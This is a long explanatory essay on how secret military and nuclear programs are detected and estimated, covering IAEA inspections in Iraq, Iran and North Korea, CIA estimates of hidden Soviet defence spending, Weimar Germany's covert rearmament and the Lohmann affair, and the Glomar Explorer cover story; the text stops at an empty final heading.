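Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. An American-led search after the invasion concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The inspectors had been right, but American officials had remembered how much an earlier inspectorate had missed and had given the new findings little weight.

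Exiles contributed to the mistake too. One, an Iraqi who had moved to Germany, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories that American officials presented to the Security Council. The Christian Science Monitor's *One-on-one with Iran's opposition* notes that exile groups have faced much closer scrutiny since then.

### False alarms: later claims about Iran

The group that announced Natanz has kept announcing secret sites. After it claimed in 2010 to have found one near Qazvin, a State Department spokesman called its past statements "some accurate, some not", as quoted in The Nation's *What the ‘Wall Street Journal’ and the MEK Get Very Wrong*. In July 2013 it alleged that Iran was preparing another underground site, near Damavand. Nobody has confirmed either site. Hibbs (2013), in *Nooks and Crannies in Iran*, warned that such an announcement would poison improving relations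 between Washington and Tehran.

In February 2015, during negotiations over the nuclear deal, the group said that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at a site under a Tehran suburb, which it called Lavizan-3. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress the next day that the United States was "well aware" of the facility but that questions about it remained. He did not confirm that uranium was being enriched there. Independent analysts found that a photograph of a supposed blast door came from a safe manufacturer's website, and that the address belonged to a company that made identity documents. Baxter (2015) wrote that "evidence really isn't there."

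A false claim is easy to make, but inspectors may need months to check it and cannot fully disprove it without access. This source has a mixed record, but inspectors cannot safely ignore it because it was right about the location of Natanz.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

The inspectors' main problem in Iran now is material that Iran did declare. Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in bombs. That stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's working figure for one bomb is 25 kg, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

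On 13 June 2025 Israel, later joined by the United States, began a 12-day bombing campaign that destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Inspectors have not seen Iran's stock of enriched uranium since. According to IAEA (2025), they were back by November at many of the sites that had not been bombed. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all field inspections in Iran that month. It resumed them in June, but only at the Bushehr power station. IAEA (2026) told its board that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. Even if inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct a year and a half of possible movements of that material.

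Inspectors also have to find a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Iran has withheld the plant's design plans. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network whose entrances American strikes hit. Iran says the plant itself was attacked, but nobody has verified this. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The plant is a shallow secret, since inspectors know it exists but cannot find out much else.

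Diplomacy has not yet restored access. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Tehran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final deal. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It suggested gradual steps towards normal inspections.

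The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. The day before, Iran had told the agency's members nobody could guarantee that its enemies would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks, as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports. This is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman described, in which inspection can expose a state's weaknesses as well as its violations. Iran's fear is reasonable after two wars. It would also be a convenient excuse if Iran had moved the uranium somewhere secret, and the agency cannot tell from Vienna whether Iran has done so.

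### North Korea from above

Inspectors have not worked in North Korea since 2009, so the IAEA relies on satellite images and public material. North Korea has sometimes supplied the best evidence itself. In November 2010 it showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a new centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. In June 2026 state media published photographs of leader Kim Jong-un touring an enrichment plant. The IAEA compared them with satellite images of a two-storey building under construction and identified the building as a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near the capital, had begun enriching uranium in January.

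Private analysts sometimes report nuclear construction before officials confirm it. In September 2026, the news service NK Pro reported an expansion of the older Yongbyon plant, and Grossi confirmed it two months later (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports Grossi's statement that builders began the extension in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October.

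Pictures are a poor guide to how much uranium these plants produce. The IAEA estimates that the second Yongbyon building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. Hecker's hosts told him in 2010 that their hall had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. If the new cascades are the same size, the building could hold up to about 9,300 centrifuges. Outside analysts can only guess how fast they spin, how often they break down and how many are running.

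## Estimating a hidden budget from outside: Western figures for Soviet defense spending

The Soviet Union published a defence budget of 17.1 billion roubles for 1980. Western estimates for the same year ranged from 48.7 billion to 107 billion. Western analysts could see many of the Soviet Union's forces, but satellite images did not show what it had paid for them. Analysts who study North Korea's enrichment plants from above have much the same difficulty.

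The published Soviet defense budget was plainly false. It stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles through the 1970s and early 1980s while the economy grew, so defense appeared to take a smaller share of output every year. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the 1980 figure was less than Soviet consumers spent on sugar and sweets in state shops.

*How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) summarises how two former officials, Yuri Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained the accounts. Accountants moved weapons purchases and military research to a budget heading for the civilian economy, which left little in the defence budget beyond the running costs of the forces. Moscow hid the spending for diplomatic reasons. From the 1960s it kept proposing that both sides cut their military budgets, and it reported cuts in its own to make the proposals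 look sincere. Stalin's government had done the same during the Geneva disarmament talks of the early 1930s.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent economist | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| William Lee, a former CIA analyst | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
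| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

### Counting and pricing

The CIA ignored the official figure and used the *building-block method*, which means counting forces and equipment, pricing each item and adding up the results. If $q_i$ is the quantity of item $i$ and $p_i$ is its price, then

$$\text{total spending} = \sum_i q_i\,p_i.$$

The CIA's *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*, a secret memorandum on its practice in December 1976, divides the Soviet effort into 45 accounts covering hundreds of programs. The counts varied in quality. For construction, analysts had data on about 95 percent of missile sites and airfields, but on 5 percent or less of the army's facilities.

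Prices were harder to estimate. For most weapons, analysts first estimated what an American manufacturer would charge to build the Soviet design, then converted that price to roubles using a ratio from goods whose prices they knew in both countries. They had good price information for ships but much less for missiles, so they based the missile ratio partly on the electronics industry's. They could not count research at all, so they estimated it from Soviet financial statistics, with little confidence.

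Wrong prices can throw an estimate far off even when the counts are right. Suppose a country has 100,000 soldiers, who cost 1,000 roubles each a year, and buys 1,000 tanks. Analysts who think a tank costs 50,000 roubles will estimate the total at 100 million plus 50 million, or 150 million roubles. If a tank really costs 200,000 roubles, the total is 300 million, twice their estimate.

The choice of currency also affects comparisons between two countries. Suppose that in the United States a soldier costs $10,000 a year and a tank costs $500,000, and that a second country has fewer soldiers but buys more tanks.

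| | Soldiers | Tanks bought | Cost at Soviet prices | Cost at American prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 million roubles | $1.5 billion |
| Second country | 50,000 | 2,000 | 450 million roubles | $1.5 billion |

Soviet and American defense efforts that are equal when priced in dollars can differ when priced in roubles, with the Soviet effort only two-thirds as large as the American. Economists call this the index number problem. Countries use more of whatever is cheap at home, so pricing one country's forces in another's currency makes them look expensive. The Soviet army had a great many conscripts who earned very little, so pricing them at American wages added an enormous sum that the Soviet government never spent.

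The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1966-76* (1977) calculated that the Soviet effort in 1976 was about 40 percent larger than the American one in dollars, but only about 25 percent larger in roubles. Becker, an economist at the RAND Corporation, thought a more detailed rouble calculation would probably shrink the Soviet lead further, as he told a House subcommittee in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (1980). That calculation would be hard to do, because the Soviet Union could not make some American weapons at any price.

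### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, told Congress that Soviet defence spending in 1975 had been 50 to 55 billion roubles, about twice the agency's earlier estimate. The agency's estimate of the share of national output spent on defence rose from about 6 percent, or 8 percent at most, to between 11 and 13 percent. A *Business Week* article, *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), broke down the change.

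| Soviet spending in 1975 (billion roubles) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Research and development | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Troops' pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

Evidence against the old estimate had been accumulating for some time. Intelligence officers had secretly obtained Soviet prices for particular items, including ships, and these did not match the CIA's. In the 1973 Middle East war, Israel captured Soviet armoured vehicles and found costly ventilation systems, unknown to the CIA, that protected crews from nuclear, chemical and biological contamination. Then one analyst from the CIA and one from the DIA got permission to search for classified Soviet figures. They found a Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles, which indicated that the CIA's total for 1970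 was only about half what it should have been.

General Daniel Graham, a former head of the DIA, said that CIA officials wanted to "squelch" this evidence until Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on a review. The CIA said it was already changing its prices and would have reached a similar total anyway. It had reason to change them, because its last full survey of Soviet civilian prices was in 1955 and analysts had updated the ratios by estimate since then.

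The CIA revised its price estimates but not its count of Soviet forces. Edward Proctor, its deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that Soviet military industry was "about half as efficient as we thought", which meant that the same tanks and missiles had cost the Soviet economy more than the agency had believed.

*Business Week* pointed out that this explanation accounted for only part of the increase. If factories were half as efficient as analysts had assumed, the cost of weapons should have doubled, but the estimate for weapons and construction had nearly quadrupled. Some of the difference may have come from weapons that were better than the CIA had assumed, like the vehicles with the ventilation systems. That would also be a change in price, but one with military consequences. The magazine found that most specialists did not seriously suspect an undercount.

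Observers also disagreed about the political meaning of the new total. According to Becker, hawks took it as new proof that Moscow was determined to gain military superiority. Representative Les Aspin concluded instead that the Soviet Union could not expand its forces much further "without pushing their people to the wall". Both readings fit the evidence, since a government that pays twice as much for the same army is both more committed and closer to its limits.

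### Team B did not cause it

Bush announced the new figures before Team B began work in the summer of 1976, so the revision could not have come from that panel, though many people believe it did. Team B was a group of outside experts, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, which Bush approved to challenge the CIA's view of Soviet strategic aims. It reported in December 1976.

Becker says the revision had been under way for at least a year before the announcement. A September 1975 letter supports him (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). In it, Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's comparisons of American and Soviet strength, told a congressional staff member that defence probably took 10 to 20 percent of Soviet output, rather than the CIA's 6 to 8 percent. He suspected that the agency's rouble-dollar ratios were too low, and reported that the CIA was now much less confident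 in its figure.

The secretly obtained Soviet figure, the captured vehicles and the twenty-year-old price survey are enough to explain why the CIA's old estimate had to change. Outsiders did put pressure on the CIA, as the popular account says. Several agencies were demanding a review of its methods in 1975, and some critics on the left thought the Pentagon had bullied it into the new number.

### A slowdown that went unnoticed

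The CIA's next large error was in the other direction. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing at about the time of the 1976 revision, but in December 1977 the agency's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* reported that defence spending had grown by 4 to 5 percent a year since 1970 and would probably keep growing at that rate into the 1980s, even though the economy was slowing.

In his chapter of *Watching the Bear*, edited by Haines and Leggett, the retired CIA economist James Noren describes how the agency learned that growth in Soviet defense spending had slowed. As late as April 1981, a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising. The analysts had looked at the weapons in development and at what Soviet forces seemed to need, and inferred that Moscow would pay for both. A review in 1982 found that purchases had been flat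 since 1975 and that growth in total spending had slowed considerably. The CIA announced this in 1983, about seven years after the change.

Noren says senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted the new estimates because President Reagan's military buildup was accelerating. The CIA never issued a draft paper arguing that Soviet planners had deliberately built the slowdown into their five-year plan for 1976–80.

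Flat spending at such a high level still bought a great deal. The CIA later calculated that between 1976 and 1983 the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles, about 5,000 fighters and more than 15,000 tanks. Readers could have underestimated the threat if they saw only the growth rate, or exaggerated it if they saw only the dollar total.

### Too low, too high, or about right?

William Lee, who had spent eleven years at the CIA, and the economist Steven Rosefielde argued that the agency's estimates were too low even after 1976. They said the agency could not count everything and attributed too much of the rise in weapon prices to inflation rather than to improvements in the weapons. The agency also kept its data secret, so outsiders could not check its work.

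Lee instead took the published output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted what civilian buyers seemed to have received, and assumed that most of the rest was weapons. A 1937 document in the Soviet archives shows that officials had worried about exactly this calculation. When civilians take most of the output, a small percentage error in their share produces a much larger one in the remainder. If an industry produces 100 units and civilians take 80, the armed forces get 20. An analyst who puts the civilian share at 84, which is 5 percent too high, will put the military share at 16, which is 20 percent too low.

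Lee's range for 1980 starts just below the CIA's figure, and Rosefielde's results were also close to the agency's. Yet Harrison notes that both men suggested the CIA had colluded in a Soviet disinformation campaign. Rosefielde thought the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States militarily and that America was unprepared for war. Lee, by contrast, thought the Soviet economy had reached its limit, so arms control would mainly restrain the United States, which could still expand.

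The economist Franklyn Holzman argued from 1980 on that the CIA's comparisons made the Soviet effort look too large, mainly because of the index number problem. He was right about the direction of the error, as the CIA had conceded, so the dispute was over its size. The size mattered because officials used the dollar comparison to argue for funding. Becker quotes a journalist who reported in 1976 that one of the Pentagon's most convincing arguments for a record budget was a CIA assessment that the Soviet Union was outspending the United States by as much as 60 percent.

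The best-known defenders are Noren and his former colleague Noel Firth, who wrote a history of the estimates. They believe that without the CIA's figures the prevailing view of Soviet programs would have been "more alarmist" and American defence spending much higher. Nobody can test this, and both men were defending their own work, but it is plausible because the CIA's main rival inside the government, the DIA, usually produced higher estimates. Becker, who had less at stake, thought the CIA probably missed some Soviet activities but saw little evidence that the shortfall was large. He considered the price ratios the weakest part of the method.

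### What should Moscow admit to?

By 1986 the false budget had become a problem for Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to convince the West that the Soviet Union was not a threat. That November the party's Central Committee resolved to be more open about military matters. The Hoover Institution article uses the papers of Vitaly Katayev, which also include the letters about biological weapons, to trace the argument that followed.

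In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the party secretary for the defence industry, reported that the state planners considered it "impermissible" to publish the true figure for defence spending. He proposed inventing a figure that included the 20 billion roubles the government already admitted to and that, as a share of national output, was "not worse than the developed capitalist countries". He seems to have meant that the share should not be lower than theirs, so that the Soviet Union would still look like an equal of the United States.

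Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, opposed disclosure because he thought the true figure would look too small. "Who would believe that the USSR had such a small military budget?" he asked. To defend the figure, the government would have to explain how cheaply it obtained soldiers and weapons. Foreign customers, who paid world prices for Soviet arms, would then learn how much profit the USSR made on them. Akhromeev also saw some use in exaggerated rumours about military spending, because they gave Soviet citizens a reason for their low standard of living.

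Seven senior officials, five of them Politburo members, adopted his arguments that summer and recommended delay. In August 1987 a deputy foreign minister admitted that the published budget covered only part of defence spending, and Gorbachev promised comparable figures within two or three years. He announced them on 30 May 1989, a few months before a parliamentary committee was due to review the next year's military budget. The new total for 1989 was 77.3 billion roubles, or 8.4 percent of national output. It included the old figure of 20.2 billion as one component, as Beliakov had wanted.

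### Why there may have been no true figure

The CIA thought actual Soviet defense spending in 1989 could be as high as 130 to 160 billion roubles. Steinberg, who questioned officials and defense managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, put it at no more than 133 billion, about 15 percent of national output. If that figure was right, Gorbachev had disclosed 58 percent of the total. Harrison, in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, judges Gorbachev's announcement to have been probably "better than a half-truth".

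Most of the disagreement concerned subsidies. On the new official basis, the armed forces spent 34.2 billion roubles on weapons in 1988. Steinberg found another 20.4 billion in direct subsidies to the arms industry, 20.5 billion in subsidies from its suppliers, and 3.8 billion that civilian production contributed within the same factories. The full cost was therefore

$$34.2 + 20.4 + 20.5 + 3.8 = 78.9 \text{ billion roubles},$$

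so each rouble the armed forces spent on weapons used up about 2.3 roubles' worth of the country's resources. The defence ministry's accounts could be accurate and still leave out more than half the cost.

According to a Russian military source, only the party leader, the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff were supposed to know the true total. Gorbachev remembered the number of people as "two or three". Even they would have had a misleading figure if the total ignored the subsidies.

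One document, if genuine, would mean that every estimate was too low. In 1991 or 1992 the British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a thirteen-page report, dated January 1981 and signed by Boris Konoplev, a regional party chief. It gave 1980 defence spending as 165.6 billion roubles. Harrison, who published its figures, calculated that even on a narrow international definition this would be more than a fifth of national output, an unprecedented burden for a major power that was neither fighting a large war nor preparing to start one.

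Harrison was suspicious of how neat the numbers were. Over five years, upkeep of the forces took exactly 40 percent of the total, weapons 25 percent, and research and construction 10 percent each. Real budgets rarely turn out so evenly. The defence ministry may have given Konoplev's staff only rough percentages, and they may have calculated the rouble figures from those. Harrison scored the document on four tests of authenticity and gave it 21 points out of 40, which leaves its authenticity uncertain. A leaked document had led the CIA to correct its estimate in 1976, but how far a leak can be trusted depends on the evidence of where it came from.

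### China and Russia

Recent estimates of Chinese and Russian military spending mostly start from the published budget and add what it seems to leave out, instead of counting individual weapons. The results still vary widely. China announced a defence budget of about $231 billion for 2024. In April 2025, SIPRI estimated that China had spent $314 billion in 2024, including items such as paramilitary forces and research funded through other budgets. In December 2024, the Pentagon had estimated $330 billion to $450 billion.

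Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, produced a much higher figure of $711 billion for 2022, about three times the official budget. She too added missing items, but she also adjusted for China's lower wages and prices to estimate what its money could buy. Her figure therefore measures something different from SIPRI's and is subject to the index number problem that Holzman raised. It is a poor measure of what China's government spends, but it may be a better guide to the size of the force the money supports.

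The economist Julian Cooper estimated in 2025 that Russia planned to spend 15.5 trillion roubles on its military that year, or 7.2 percent of national output. The budget's chapter on national defence contained 13.5 trillion, and he found the rest under other headings. Some of the cost of the war may not be in the budget at all. In January 2025 Craig Kennedy of Harvard's Davis Center, a former banker, estimated that the Russian state had pushed banks into lending $210 billion to $250 billion to companies involved in the war, on terms the banks would not otherwise have offered. If the companies cannot repay, the government may have to rescue the banks, and part of the cost of the war will then appear in the accounts years later as a banking loss.

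## The ways secret programs are exposed

A single piece of evidence, such as the Konoplev report on Soviet defence spending, seldom settles whether a secret program exists or how large it is. In most of the cases so far, one source raised a suspicion and another confirmed it, sometimes decades later.

| Program | What first alerted outsiders | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Soviet spies, from 1941 | American announcement, August 1945 |
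| Bombing of Cambodia | Newspaper report, May 1969 | Officer's testimony, July 1973 |
| Chevaline | New government's disclosure, 1980 | Parliamentary audit, 1982 |
| Timber Wind | Leaked documents, 1991 | Pentagon inspector general, 1992 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Emigrants' reports of the Sverdlovsk deaths, 1979 | Defector, 1989, and Yeltsin's admission, 1992 |
| Soviet defence spending | Western counts of Soviet forces | Partial Soviet admissions, 1987–89 |
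| Dimona | American spy planes, 1958 | Technician's photographs, 1986 |
| South Africa's bombs | Soviet satellite pictures, 1977 | President's speech, 1993, then inspectors |
| Iraq's calutrons | Defector, 1991 | Inspectors, 1991 |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | Inspectors' samples, 1992 | Nothing, as to the quantity |
| Natanz | American intelligence, about 2001 | Inspectors, February 2003 |
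| Fordow | Western intelligence, before 2009 | Iran's own letter, September 2009 |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | Inspectors' samples, 2008 |
| Volkswagen | University road tests, 2014 | Employee, August 2015 |
| Uber | Employees who spoke to a newspaper, 2017 | City audit, 2017 |
| Theranos | Employees who spoke to a newspaper, 2015 | Securities regulator's complaint, 2018 |
| Boeing | Fatal crash, 2018 | Company's admission, 2021 |

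In at least nine of these 17 cases, someone with inside knowledge talked or passed on documents. Inspectors raised the first alarm only in North Korea, but much of the confirmation came from inspectors and auditors. The table leaves out programs that nobody has exposed, just as the counts of corporate fraud leave out undetected fraud.

### What each channel can show

An insider can explain what a building is for, which a photograph seldom shows. Pasechnik explained the purpose of institutes that Western intelligence already suspected. But compartments limit what any one person has seen, and a defector who wants asylum or attention may exaggerate or even invent a story, as the Iraqi exile did about mobile weapons laboratories. A whistleblower usually goes to a regulator or a reporter, whereas a defector goes to a foreign intelligence service, which then decides who else to tell.

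Accidents can expose secret programs because officials cannot control when they happen and have trouble hiding the deaths or wreckage. Officials can still offer an innocent explanation, as Soviet officials did when they blamed tainted meat for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk. Accidents expose careless programs rather than large ones, and the exposure comes too late to prevent harm.

Physical signatures can show a site's location and size, but they are a poor guide to its purpose. Analysts also tend to find what they expect, which is how they missed Iraq's calutrons and suspected a reactor in an empty North Korean tunnel. Governments can fake signatures as well as hide them. Germany concealed its air force for years and then, in 1935, began to exaggerate it. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how the Germans repainted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in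 mass displays beside fighters that lacked suitable weapons. British officials had believed low estimates for years, but within months they accepted inflated ones.

A rival's intelligence service can combine all this evidence and often finds a program first. But outsiders can rarely check its conclusions, and its government may exaggerate them or keep them secret. Other governments accept inspectors' evidence more readily, but inspectors see only what their mandate and their hosts allow. A report that finds nothing wrong after a visit managed by the hosts can do harm, as at Dimona.

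Journalists and opposition groups mostly depend on other people's evidence, so any errors in it carry over into their reports. But they can present that evidence to the public and every overseer at once. Governments can punish them for doing so. In 1929 the Berlin magazine *Die Weltbühne* described secret military aviation, and a court later sentenced the author and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison.

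A new government can open its predecessor's files and may be glad to do so. It has less reason to expose a program it wants to keep, which is why Churchill did not make a scandal of Attlee's secret atomic bomb program. The officials who ran the program may also keep their jobs, as they did under Yeltsin.

Financial records can show that a program exists and roughly how large it is, but rarely its purpose. Auditors found the reconnaissance office's surplus by tracing its funds, but none of the exposures in the table began that way. Legislatures had usually approved the budgets in which officials hid the spending. A secret fund is easier to find when it does business with ordinary companies, because lenders and shareholders want to see accounts, as the German navy learned in 1927.

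### Germany's secret rearmament

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft and submarines. An Allied commission inspected German sites, and the German parliament, the Reichstag, voted on the military budget.

According to Gordon, the inspectors made more than 800 visits over six weeks in September and October 1924. But many sites had advance warning, and a liaison office in the German defence ministry obstructed the work. The inspectors also chased false rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled into machine guns.

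Germany did some of its most important work in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. The two governments made secret military agreements from 1922, and Germany trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, south of Moscow. Other plans included a poison gas plant and schools for tank and gas warfare, according to HistoryNet. The German army officially discharged the officers it sent to Lipetsk and disguised aircraft flying there as mail planes. To pay for the work, officials inflated the published budget's estimates for items such as parts and labour, then diverted the excess after the Reichstag approved the budget.

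The historian Ian Johnson pieced together the secret German-Soviet alliance from records in 23 archives. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* reports that he found seven of Germany's eight aircraft manufacturers did research at Soviet sites. Johnson argues that Germany could not have started the Second World War without this work. The sites contributed designs and trained specialists rather than large forces, since most of the growth in German forces came after the sites closed in 1933.

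In December 1926, newspapers exposed Germany's secret rearmament in the Soviet Union. Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), an extract from a history by Frank McDonough, describes the *Manchester Guardian*'s report on German aircraft and gas plants there. Dockworkers in Stettin had seen ships bring in Soviet shells and admitted taking extra pay to keep quiet. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democratic deputy, presented the evidence in the Reichstag, where he was immune from prosecution. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to answer, saying the details concerned past events, according to the Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926). The next day the Reichstag brought down his government by 249 votes to 171.

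This was a limited victory for oversight. The Nationalists, who had called Scheidemann a traitor, voted with him because they wanted to join the next government. They joined it in January, under Marx, and Otto Gessler, the defence minister whose resignation Scheidemann had demanded, kept his post. A dispatch in Papers Past's *German Political Crisis* had predicted that secret arming "must in future fail".

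The Allies already knew a good deal. The Spectator's *Republicans versus Monarchists in Germany* (1926) said that British newspapers had for months been printing facts that now surprised the Germans. In its final report, the Allied commission concluded that Germany had never intended to disarm. But the commission had no decisive proof, and Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany. The Allies withdrew the inspectors on 31 January 1927, about six weeks after Scheidemann's speech.

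### Captain Lohmann's businesses

Captain Walter Lohmann ran the German navy's transport division and, from early 1923, its secret funds. *The Lohmann Affair*, a CIA article for American intelligence officers, reconstructs his activities from captured naval and cabinet records. He had nearly $30 million, at least $25 million of it from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered scrapped. Lohmann chose the one auditor who checked his books, and the auditor had no authority to question whether a payment was wise.

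Lohmann spent much of the money on projects the navy wanted. He subsidised a submarine design office in the Netherlands and helped arrange for a Spanish shipyard to build one of the office's submarines. He bought an aircraft company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. He financed a flying service that trained about a dozen naval officers a year. Most of the payments went through the Berliner Bankverein, a bank in which he had bought a controlling interest.

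By about 1926 the fund was running down, and Lohmann tried to refill it by going into business. He backed one company that planned to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. A third was supposed to take the British bacon market from the Danes, and he thought its refrigerator ships could carry troops in a war, but the company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

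His largest failure was Phoebus, a film company with capital of about $1 million. He put more than $2.5 million into it because he wanted patriotic films and foreign offices that could shelter spies. He told his superiors about only one of his five grants to the company, and he signed two government loan guarantees himself.

Kurd Wenkel, a financial reporter at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, came to suspect that Phoebus had official support. A former director who had resigned in disgust told him about Lohmann and the guarantees, apparently out of spite. Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927. He had found the money but wrongly thought the navy was using it to strengthen the political right. His articles mentioned the Bankverein, which could have led other reporters to most of the secret program, but nobody followed it up.

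The cabinet suspended Lohmann and put pressure on the newspaper, while Marx spoke privately to party leaders. The cabinet needed the Reichstag's approval to repay the Phoebus loans, so it first announced that Gessler and the navy's commander would resign. This left deputies with a scandal about waste for which two senior men were already taking responsibility, but they kept pressing for the facts. In March 1928 the budget committee voted to publish an official report on Phoebus, and the cabinet seemed to resist, according to MARCHIVUM's *Der Phöbusfilm-Skandal*.

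Only one deputy, the Communist Ernst Schneller, brought up the treaty. He correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping, in preparation for a joint attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream German press ignored him. Lohmann escaped a court martial, partly because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations, and retired on a reduced pension.

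Foreign newspapers missed the violations too. The CIA article suggests that the British and French governments probably understood the affair and chose to ignore it. The article was written without British or French records, but the guess fits both governments' behaviour a few months earlier.

The scandal led the cabinet to run the secret program better, by setting up a commission of the service chiefs, the finance minister and the head of the national audit office to approve secret projects. Illegal spending then tripled, from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, without another such scandal. Bergien (2008) points out in *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* that many officials who knew about secret rearmament supported it.

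Parliament remained uninformed even after the Lohmann case. Prosecutors at Nuremberg quoted an outline for a German naval history, reproduced in PHDN (1945), that described the navy's early rearmament as hidden from both government and legislature until that case. This description is too kind to Gessler, who had trusted Lohmann with the money. According to the outline, the government tacitly approved of the rearmament after 1928, but the legislature was still not told.

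Schuessler's secret official history, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (1937), records that Hitler's government dispensed with the new commission and greatly enlarged the navy's special budget. By 1936, according to Gordon, Germany's published military budget was about 340 million marks and its secret one was more than three billion.

### The Glomar Explorer

In 1974 the CIA used a specially built ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to raise part of a Soviet submarine from more than three miles down in the Pacific. The billionaire Howard Hughes provided the cover story, that the ship was mining the seabed. Shortly before the ship sailed, burglars stole documents from Hughes's company, including one that linked him to the CIA and the ship. The CIA asked the FBI to help find them, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*,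 the search drew attention, and reporters began to hear rumours.

William Colby, the CIA's director, persuaded the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Newsweek*, *Time* and two television networks to hold the story, according to Time's *The Press*. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a garbled version in February 1975, but moved it to page 18 in later editions after a CIA official telephoned. The *New York Times* had warned that it would publish if others were about to, as it explained in an article kept by the CIA, so one refusal was enough to end the delay. The columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story on 18 March, and the *New York Times* followed the next day.

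According to Time's *ESPIONAGE*, Colby argued that Moscow still did not know about the operation and that the ship would return that summer for the rest of the submarine. But an article from the U.S. Naval Institute says that a Soviet naval attaché told an American officer in December 1974 that Moscow knew about the attempt, and that going back "would mean war". The claim rests on a retired admiral's 2010 account, and Colby may never have heard of the remark. If the account is accurate, editors were withholding from American readers something that Soviet officials already knew. The Harvard Crimson's *It's All in the Family* complained that most editors had taken Colby's word for the operation's importance, whereas Anderson found naval sources who doubted it.

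After the story broke, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to admit the bare facts. Colby replied that an admission would pressure Moscow to respond, and President Ford took his advice. When a journalist requested records, the CIA would "neither confirm nor deny" its connection with the ship. Agencies still give this "Glomar response" to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so a requester cannot tell whether there is a secret to pursue. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) published a CIA history of the operation, but the agency had removed the cost overruns and any account of how much it recovered. Bennett (2024) concludes that historians still cannot fully establish what happened.

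### Three gaps

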